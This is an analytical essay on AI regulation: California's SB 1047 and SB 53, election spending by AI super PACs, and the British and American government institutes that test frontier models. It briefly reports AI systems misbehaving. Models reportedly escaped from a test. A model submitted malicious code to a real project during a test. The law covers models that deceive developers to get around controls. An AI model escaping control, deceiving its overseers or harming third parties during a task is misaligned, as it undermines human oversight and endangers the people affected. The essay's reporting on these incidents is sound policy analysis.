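In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that proposes it and helps to write it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit run by Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, and the Action Fund is its lobbying arm. Wiener, who had been going to discussion evenings about AI in San Francisco, contacted the centre first, and *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024) reports that this was "partially" why the centre set up the Action Fund. The centre had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, which also funded the first Horizon fellows.

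The other two sponsors had different interests. Encode Justice was a youth movement, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, wanted a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for academics and start-ups. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, suggests that the groups agreed to combine their requests in one bill.

SB 1047 became milder as it went through the legislature. Under the March 2024 version, a developer could avoid the main safeguards only by certifying before training, under penalty of perjury, that it could rule out hazardous capabilities. By August, amendments had replaced this with a duty to take reasonable care, and exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train.

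### What it required, and who objected

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. It required developers to write a safety plan, follow it and publish a redacted copy. They also had to be able to shut their models down completely and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

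The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024). Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made similar objections (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, also opposed the bill. Elon Musk's company xAI supported it, and Anthropic did too after some amendments.

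Some opponents called SB 1047 an attempt at regulatory capture by the big AI companies. Three of the biggest opposed the bill, which is evidence against this claim, although Hendrycks was a safety adviser to xAI.

The bill's shutdown requirement covered only the copies of a model that its developer controlled. Li argued that the requirement would destroy open-source AI, presumably because nobody can switch off a model that other people have downloaded. Another clause did threaten open models, because it required developers to take reasonable care that modified versions of their models posed no unreasonable risk. That is hard to do once anyone can download and alter a model.

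Gorrell's article, which Pirate Wires (2024) published on 19 July, accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety tools, which launched publicly while the legislature was considering the bill. Gorrell pointed out that these tools might provide the data that the bill's audits would need. Six days after the article appeared, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it took no position on SB 1047 and would never be a compliance auditor.

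Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan only after the press had criticised him. He could then no longer profit from the bill through the company, but this didn't settle whether the prospect of profit had affected the drafting. Still, Astral Codex Ten puts the stake at about $20 million. If that is even roughly right, he is unlikely to have backed the bill mainly for the money.

### The veto

Both houses passed SB 1047 by more than three to one. Voters seemed to support it too, by 62 per cent to 25 per cent in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

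In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and that it might have to act alone if Congress didn't. But he thought the bill covered the wrong models. Smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting. He wrote that any law had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

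False comfort is a real danger, but it probably wasn't Newsom's main reason, because the law he signed a year later also applies only to the largest models. Wiener complained that Newsom had criticized the bill in his veto message both for going too far and for not going far enough. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a press release from the three sponsors, Wiener said he would have welcomed these comments from the governor's office while there was still time to change the bill.

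Astral Codex Ten blames donors for Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Ron Conway, a technology investor, gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election and reportedly lobbied against the bill. But Newsom could also have sincerely feared that the bill would hurt an industry that matters a great deal to California, and nobody outside his office can tell which reason weighed more. The sponsors had won over the legislature, but they also needed the governor's support.

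### The governor's expert group

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that he had asked Li, Carnegie Endowment president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and UC Berkeley computing dean Jennifer Tour Chayes for a report on how California should approach AI. Li's opposition to the bill probably made the report more credible to industry. Deborah Raji, who had criticised Horizon's donor network for emphasising future catastrophes, helped to write or edit it. The reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who had supported the bill.

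Newsom had asked for evidence, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) argued that evidence includes modelling and lessons from history as well as harms that have already happened. For example, nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. The report also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

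Experts still disagreed about how likely the worst outcomes were, so Bommasani and colleagues mostly recommended policies that would produce more evidence. They did not endorse any bill, but they wanted companies to publish information about their safety practices and tests and to report harmful incidents. They also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and for outsiders who test models. They accepted thresholds based on computation as imperfect but necessary, provided the state could revise or replace them.

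### What became law

Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, with the Secure AI Project in place of the Action Fund (California Senate Rules Committee, *SB 53*, 2025). This time, the advocates could point to recommendations in the report by the governor's own experts. In a letter that the committee reproduces, supporters match the bill's provisions to passages in the report. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) also found that SB 53 adopted key elements of the report.

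The table compares SB 1047 with the final text of SB 53, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
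| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Outside checks | Independent audit every year | Developer discloses how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, and some contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
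| Largest fine for a developer | 10 per cent of the cost of the model's computing, then 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| CalCompute | Plan for a public cluster | Plan for a public cluster |

The report's recommendations on disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblowers became law, though the whistleblower rules cover fewer people than SB 1047's. The report's proposals for outside testing mostly didn't become law. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to hire an evaluator and gives evaluators no legal protection. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change which developers it covered, but under the final version the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

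The two bills differ most in their fines. If a developer spent $500 million on computing for a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face one.

SB 53 also doesn't require developers to report many near misses. SB 1047 would have required them to report whenever a model acted on its own in a way that clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody got hurt. Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model generally has to report it only if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026, OpenAI probably had to report it only if the models had deceived the company.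 An aviation regulator that heard only about crashes would learn much less than one that also heard about near collisions, and Bommasani and colleagues had wanted reporting so that the state could learn.

SB 53 is the stricter bill in a few respects. It covers models that cost less than $100 million to train if they exceed the computation threshold. Large developers must also regularly summarize for the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally.

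### How much the experts changed

SB 53's findings twice mention the governor's expert group, so its influence is better documented than that of most advisers. But SB 1047 included published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections before the group existed, so legislators may have cited the group's report to support what they already wanted. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, suggested splitting it into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection or transparency. The experts probably contributed most by identifying the parts of SB 1047 that Newsom could accept and giving him a reason to accept them.

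The legislature's views seem to have changed little. The state Senate passed SB 53 by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), about the same margin as the final version of SB 1047. Newsom's decision did change, but the expert report wasn't the only possible reason. SB 53 required less than SB 1047. By then Donald Trump had also revoked Biden's AI order, which strengthened the case for a state law. And the major AI companies had started publishing safety plans voluntarily, so a law requiring the plans added little to what those companies already did.

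SB 1047 may also have made SB 53 possible. Newsom set up the expert group as part of his response to the first bill, and without that bill he might never have asked for a report. But SB 1047 may instead have delayed a law, because the sponsors might have got one a year earlier if they had asked only for disclosure in 2024. The veto message doesn't settle this, and its objection to covering only the largest models would have applied to a disclosure bill as well.

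SB 53's success may have weakened New York's RAISE Act, which the state's legislature passed in 2025. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, the bill would have required large AI companies to ensure that their models created no unreasonable risk of mass casualties, a duty that Wiener had dropped. In December 2025, Transformer reported that New York's governor was trying to turn the bill into a version of SB 53. She might have weakened it anyway, but after SB 53 passed she had a milder law to copy.

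### Preemption and the super PACs

SB 1047 may have done its supporters more damage outside California, by provoking the AI industry into a national campaign against state regulation. In June 2025, Congress was debating whether to ban state AI laws for ten years, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. After that proposal failed, the industry launched Leading the Future in August. It is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give it to candidates. In December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

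The super PAC Leading the Future planned to spend up to $125 million on candidates who wanted a single national approach to AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The super PAC's main donors were Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Andreessen's firm had campaigned hard against SB 1047, so the super PAC probably has some connection to that campaign.

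But the industry had other reasons to start a super PAC. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry, which with its affiliates had put $133 million into congressional races in 2024 and backed the winner in 52 of 61. The two groups share a strategist, and Andreessen and Horowitz are among Fairshake's biggest donors. State legislators also introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024, on subjects from watermarks to automated decisions. The industry might well have started Leading the Future even if Wiener had never written a bill.

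Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. One advertisement said he would empower "dysfunctional bureaucrats" and falsely claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried were backing him. Other messages attacked his past work for Palantir, a contractor to the immigration authorities. Many of the group's advertisements don't mention AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes one that presented Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "Trump conservative".

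In response, two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want stricter rules. Carson called Leading the Future "the forcing function". Anthropic pledged $20 million in early 2026 and eventually provided half of the $80 million that Public First's advocacy arm had raised by the summer, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Any backlash to early advocacy also brought supporters of stricter rules money they might not otherwise have had, though most of it came from Anthropic and people close to it.

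### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft framework called the Great American AI Act. In return for preemption, it would, by Leicht's account, have copied the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law and made them easier to enforce. It would also have given more money to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

The federal proposal would have spread California's rules to the whole country, which would be odd for part of a backlash. State laws had given Congress provisions to copy and safety advocates something to trade. A federal law would also be harder for one governor to weaken. But preemption would stop states from going further, so only Congress could fix the federal rules if they proved inadequate.

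Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First, ran the advertisements against Trahan. Leicht says the ads ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. He thinks the main safety groups expected a better deal if they waited, and had committed themselves to the broad alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium. Most of its other members would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on frontier AI.

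Some of this alliance dates from the debate over SB 1047, when Encode Justice recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. After the veto, Ball warned that the AI safety movement could become "just another generic left-wing cause". SB 1047 may have harmed its own side most by helping to create a coalition that could block laws more easily than it could agree on one. But without that coalition, the moratorium might have passed and overridden SB 53 before California could enforce it.

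### What the midterms showed

Three politicians known for state AI laws ran for Congress in 2026. If early advocacy had turned voters against its own side, they should have done badly. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Wiener won, as did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's law. Bores lost his primary in June, but not for lack of money, since Public First had spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him.

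Two wins out of three are weak evidence that the penalty is small. Democrats did very well across the country in November, and Wiener and Rutinel might have won without ever mentioning AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign, so he at least thought it would help.

The results for the two networks were as follows, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

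| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is misleading because many of its candidates were in safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Most of the candidates Leading the Future supported in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, including Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Public First's record was mixed too, and several Republicans it supported lost, according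 to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Some donors had already left Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested after the Bores race, and Brockman cancelled a further gift of $25 million. Conway, who had reportedly lobbied against SB 1047, said he would not donate again. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

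Voters had turned against the AI industry by then, but mostly for reasons unrelated to Wiener's bills. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, which people blamed for higher electricity bills, and a series of AI-enabled hacks had frightened the public. Someone who voted against a data centre may have no opinion on whether developers should publish safety plans. The midterms therefore show that supporting AI rules did not seriously hurt candidates in 2026, but they don't show that advocacy in 2024 had made such rules popular.

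Some politicians may also have stayed quiet or decided not to propose a bill, and election results can't show how many. In early 2026, Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation said members of both parties were scared that the AI industry would do what Fairshake had done. After the election, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, expected members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money.

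Blocking a law is still much easier than passing one. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A bill to preempt state laws needs 60 votes too, so SB 53 may survive for some time even if Congress can't agree on anything better. If preemption comes to a vote in the next Congress, Wiener will have to decide whether to let a federal law override his own.

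## Government institutes that test AI models in Britain and the United States

California's SB 53 leaves AI companies to test their own models. Britain and the United States also have government institutes whose staff do some of this testing. The staff give a model a task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, then tell the developer what they found and brief officials. Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model, so its staff are advisers, though unlike most advisers they work from their own measurements. The two institutes do similar work and sometimes test a model together, but their governments have treated them very differently.

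### From taskforce to institute in Britain

Rishi Sunak's government announced an AI taskforce in April 2023 and gave it £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had written about the dangers of a race to build superhuman AI, chaired it, and Matt Clifford, another investor, helped set it up. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised early or priority access to their models. That November, when Sunak hosted his AI summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

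Governments struggle to hire AI researchers because companies pay several times a civil service salary. The Treasury let the institute add an allowance for technical skills to normal pay. The institute has advertised research posts at up to £145,000 a year, more than half of which is the allowance. This is well below what an AI company would offer, but enough to attract people who want to do the work for other reasons.

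In February 2025, the Labour government that replaced Sunak's renamed Britain's institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or free speech. Some advisers had already feared that such subjects would be neglected. Jess Whittlestone, who led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and advised officials before the Bletchley summit, told TIME in 2023 that she almost worried the attention to extreme risks had "gone too far". She thought inequality, disinformation and concentration of power were getting too little attention.

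The institute kept its influence after it was renamed. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the institute worked with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributed to other regulators' work. Its senior staff included Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser, and an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency. Its American counterpart had less than a third as many staff.

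### What the tests measure

Much of the institutes' published work is about hacking. The British institute (UK AISI) tests models' hacking ability with narrow tasks, which each check one skill, and "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

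In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AppSec Adventures' summary of the institute's results, reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of the expert-level narrow tasks. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of these tasks.

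By July the best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and two of them finished the range, one in six of ten attempts and the other in seven. These figures come from NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the British and American institutes produced together. The American centre is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, averaged 17 steps and finished once. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

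Officials need help interpreting such numbers. A model with a long-run success rate of 30 per cent has about a 15 per cent chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts, so one success against three is weak evidence of a real difference. The average number of steps is more informative. The range also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately included a route through it. A model that completes the range could attack a small, badly protected company on its own, but it may well fail against a bank.

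Such tests can also cause harm directly. In July 2026, a model with internet access submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test run by the British institute, though the institute said no harm resulted.

### Can an institute stand in for rules?

Sunak used the institute as an argument against early legislation. In a speech a week before the Bletchley summit, he said Britain would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand. The government would first build the expertise to test models itself.

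Testers can change a test in a week, whereas Parliament may need two years to change a law. Testing also uncovers real faults. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found. A developer that fixes such a weakness before release makes its product safer without a new law.

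The institute can also help where British law would not reach, as with Kimi K3, whose maker, Moonshot, is in Beijing. The two institutes published their joint assessment a week after the model came out and a few days before Moonshot was due to let anyone download it. They warned that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Neither institute could have prevented the release, and a British statute probably couldn't have either, but companies could read the results before deciding whether to use the model.

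The argument is weaker for companies that Britain could regulate. They choose what to show the testers and when, and they can ignore the findings. A company that expects a bad result also has the strongest reason to delay access, so voluntary testing may work worst for the models that most need it. In 2023 Whittlestone wanted the summit to lead to accountability and oversight, "not just relying on pinky promises from companies". Access to the models has become more regular since then, but it still depends on the companies' consent.

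In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, repeated the idea in vaguer terms. Ministers later said a bill would make the companies' voluntary agreements on testing binding. They had not published one by the end of 2025, and the institute still had no regulatory powers in July 2026.

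It is unclear whether the institute has made an AI law in Britain less likely, because that depends on what ministers would have done without it, and they are unlikely to say. It may have given them an excuse for delay, since a minister facing questions about dangerous AI can truthfully say that Britain has a large team testing it. But the institute already existed when Labour promised a law, so it did not remove the demand for one. Ministers had other reasons to wait, including the hope of attracting AI investment and of avoiding a quarrel with Donald Trump. The institute's research might also make an eventual law better, since its staff know what a test can establish and how long it takes. On this evidence the institute has been useful, though Britain still lacks the rules that its work would supplement.

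### The American institute and its directors

Joe Biden's Commerce Department founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as the British one. The institute's early work included draft guidance for developers and joint testing with Britain, according to NIST. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science", and in it Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

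The complaint didn't fit the institute well, because the institute had no power to regulate anyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls the renaming "more than cosmetic" because it moved the emphasis from safety to innovation. But the staff went on testing frontier models much as before. The new name may even have helped the team survive, by letting Trump's officials treat a Biden creation as their own.

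Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as director of the US institute on a Monday in April 2026. The White House had pushed him out by Thursday because he had worked at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Commerce Department gave a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction while he was still joining.

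A government has some reason to worry about a tester who recently worked for a company whose models he will test, but it could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic. His background was also normal for the field. Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, had led alignment research at OpenAI, and Leung had worked there too. The decision not to employ him is more likely explained by the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Mitchell notes that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview at the time. If so, the government was willing to use Anthropic's best model but not to employ a former Anthropic researcher to test it. Applicants could therefore already lose a government job because of a past employer five months before Trump's officials began attacking effective altruism by name.

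Chris Fall replaced Burns. He had a doctorate in neuroscience and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He had experience managing government research but not building AI models. He resigned in July, after three months. Financial Express reports that officials gave no reason and that the appointment was apparently always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

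It is unclear how much either man's departure changed. Fall took part in technical talks with Anthropic over the June order to withdraw its models, and the centre seems to have tested a model days before that order. But Transformer found that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the outcome, which depended more on a struggle between people close to the president. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for reporting software flaws across the government, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the list of participants did not include CAISI. Burns knew more about frontier models than Fall did, but the centre did not lack knowledge. He might have mattered more for recruitment, since a good researcher would probably rather work for someone who has done the same job.

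### The end of most published evaluations

The centre used to publish its findings on particular models, at least Chinese ones. For example, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* concluded in late 2025 that an earlier Moonshot model was the most capable Chinese model when it was released but still lagged behind the leading American models. Other evaluations covered DeepSeek's models.

In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put Trump's new executive order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that internal testing continued. A month earlier, the White House had made the centre take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought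 the order had created a new group to do work the centre was already doing.

OpenAI lobbied to protect the centre and increase its funding and responsibilities. The company may have sincerely valued the testing, but it also had a commercial reason to prefer a civilian body it knew well, because security agencies might judge a model risky and delay its launch. OpenAI's support is therefore weak evidence that the centre was an effective check on the company.

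The centre has stopped regularly publishing its findings, but it can still publish methods, and it has published results for at least one Chinese model. Some later accounts have exaggerated the halt. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) stated in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared in July, about six weeks after the halt, and the centre updated it in August. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance from the centre. "Uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from using a model, and "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The centre had by then become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

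Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and another White House official in June. He accepted that the National Security Agency should assess models for security threats, but asked that CAISI be allowed to publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He thought published research helped American developers and outside testers, and helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

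In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked Lutnick why the centre could not publish its reports. His main complaint was that Trump's own AI plan had told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions and, where appropriate, publish the results, but it had reportedly stopped releasing them (Khanna, 2026). The same month, five Democratic senators criticised the administration's secret standards for deciding whether a model threatens national security (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

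A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help someone else do it, and a company may show testers more if it knows that rivals won't read about it. These are good reasons to leave out details, but they don't justify withholding everything. The Kimi K3 assessment gives scores, explains the tests and states their limits without telling anyone how to carry out an attack.

### Closer to the White House

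In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials, who wanted anonymity to protect people still working there.

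Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, sees a move towards treating model safety as a national security matter, which officials decide in secret with less room for privacy and civil rights. A more hopeful view is that people who work near the president get heard, which may bring the testing centre more money.

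The American centre would benefit from more money. Most of the leading developers are in the US, but Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, about an eighth of the $80 million to $90 million that Britain spends on its institute. Transformer puts the gap lower, at almost six to one, because it also counts a $10 million loan spread over two years.

Britain's experience suggests that a testing institute can be close to power and still publish its findings. Leung advised the prime minister while her institute published results for named models, and it also published under a director from GCHQ. The American record so far is less encouraging. In April, according to Reuters, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the American centre. In the following months the centre lost its right to publish freely, had little influence on the decisions about Anthropic and was left out of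 Gold Eagle. Cairncross, who was supposed to bring the centre closer to the president, was one of the officials who told it to stop publishing.

The plan also soon lost one of its two managers when the White House replaced Cairncross in November with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Someone familiar with the decision said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Davies has run cybersecurity for large companies and may have more use for a team of testers. But the arrangement was informal and depended on the people who made it, so she had no formal obligation to work with the centre's staff.

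None of the reports shows that anyone has changed a finding. The evidence supports the worry that results are kept quiet much better than the worry that they are altered, and so far it gives little support to the hope of more influence. The larger funding proposals came from Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would double the centre's appropriation to $20 million and write its duties into law. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that a legal basis would protect the centre from a hostile administration. A legal basis would make the centre harder to close, but a White House could still keep the centre's results secret unless the law also required publication.

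### What people may wrongly infer from silence

If people know that the government tests AI models but never see the results, they may believe a model has passed when nobody has said so. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one model in ten has a serious flaw, and that testers find 80 per cent of these flaws and never raise a false alarm. A model known to have passed would have about a 2 per cent chance of a serious flaw, while a model known only to have been tested would have a 10 per cent chance.

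| What has happened | Chance that the model has a serious flaw |
|---|---|
| Nobody has tested it | 10% |
| Testers publish every result and report no flaw | 2.2% |
| Testers publish nothing, and developers ignore them | 10% |
| Testers publish nothing, and developers fix half the flaws they hear about | 6% |

Someone who takes silence for a clean result will put the chance at 2.2 per cent. If developers ignore the testers, the true chance is more than four times as high. Private testing that leads to some repairs reduces the danger, which is a good reason to continue it. But people will still think the model is nearly three times safer than it is.

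They may also wrongly assume that the testers could have stopped a dangerous release, or that the tests covered everything. The classified test under Trump's June order measures hacking ability. An official in another department who hears that a model has "been through government testing" could wrongly conclude that someone had checked whether it helps people make biological weapons. A developer could encourage either mistake without lying by announcing that the government had tested its model and leaving out the result.

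Published results can mislead too. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods looked only at the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way. The draft guidance of November is useful because readers can notice this kind of weakness only if the institute publishes its methods.

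Most of the public does not seem to have been reassured. Fear of AI grew in the autumn of 2026, and the silence led Budd, Khanna and others to ask questions. People who had never heard of the centre could not have been reassured by it. False reassurance is a greater danger among officials who know that testing exists but can't see the results, such as those at a state regulator or an agency buying AI software. The danger could also grow when attention moves elsewhere.

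Company promises could make the problem worse. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, without explaining how the government would check on them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what government testing is for if companies are also setting up their own evaluators and hiring outside ones. One answer is that a company can end an outside evaluator's access or contract if it dislikes the results. A company can also refuse access to a government tester, but only the government can replace that tester with a friendlier one, as it did with Burns.

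### Staying or leaving

A tester at the American centre in late 2026 had to decide whether her work still did any good. If she stayed, she could go on finding flaws and telling developers about them, which doesn't depend on publication. She could brief officials who had clearance to see the results. She could also help keep the team together for a time when the government wanted its advice again, since expanding an existing team is much easier than assembling one during an emergency. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, thinks that time could come quickly. He told Transformer that if "some scary thing happens", officials may suddenly want to strengthen the centre.

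The case for staying is stronger if nobody capable would replace her. Britain can offer a technical researcher more money, a larger team and her name on published work. The American centre can offer less on all three counts, and Burns's removal gave applicants from Anthropic a reason not to try. If she left, her post might stay empty for months. That is unlike the legislative jobs where a capable runner-up is waiting, so an ordinary member of a small testing team may have a larger counterfactual effect than a better-known adviser.

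But staying can also help to mislead people. The centre's reputation depends on its staff, whom Transformer describes as some of the best technical talent in Washington. If the White House distorted the centre's findings to claim that a model was acceptable, people would be more likely to believe the claim because they trusted Christiano and his colleagues.

It is useful to distinguish between test results that officials keep secret and results that they change. An accurate secret report can still lead to a repair or a warning, so a tester who disagrees with the secrecy may reasonably stay and argue. An altered report does harm that leaving the tester's job vacant would not, because officials would act on it. A tester would do well to decide in advance not to sign such a report, since refusing is harder after a series of small changes that each seemed tolerable. Before resigning, she could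 take the matter to an inspector general or a congressional committee.

Leaving would let her speak more freely, though not about classified results. The public learned about the informal reporting arrangement from two people who had already left government. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew far more attention than his work there had, and a series of policy changes by Trump followed. His case is a poor guide for most testers, because he resigned from a famous company weeks after an alarming incident, and a second or third resignation would have attracted less notice. A tester who leaves quietly for a better-paid job gives up her influence at the centre and gains none elsewhere.

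She could also move to an institute or outside group that still publishes. British researchers test many of the same American models, so she could still use her skills, and developers could still learn about the flaws she found. But the officials who decide whether to restrict those models are in Washington, and they would have one fewer person nearby to explain what a test result means.

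## Advisers with a financial stake in AI

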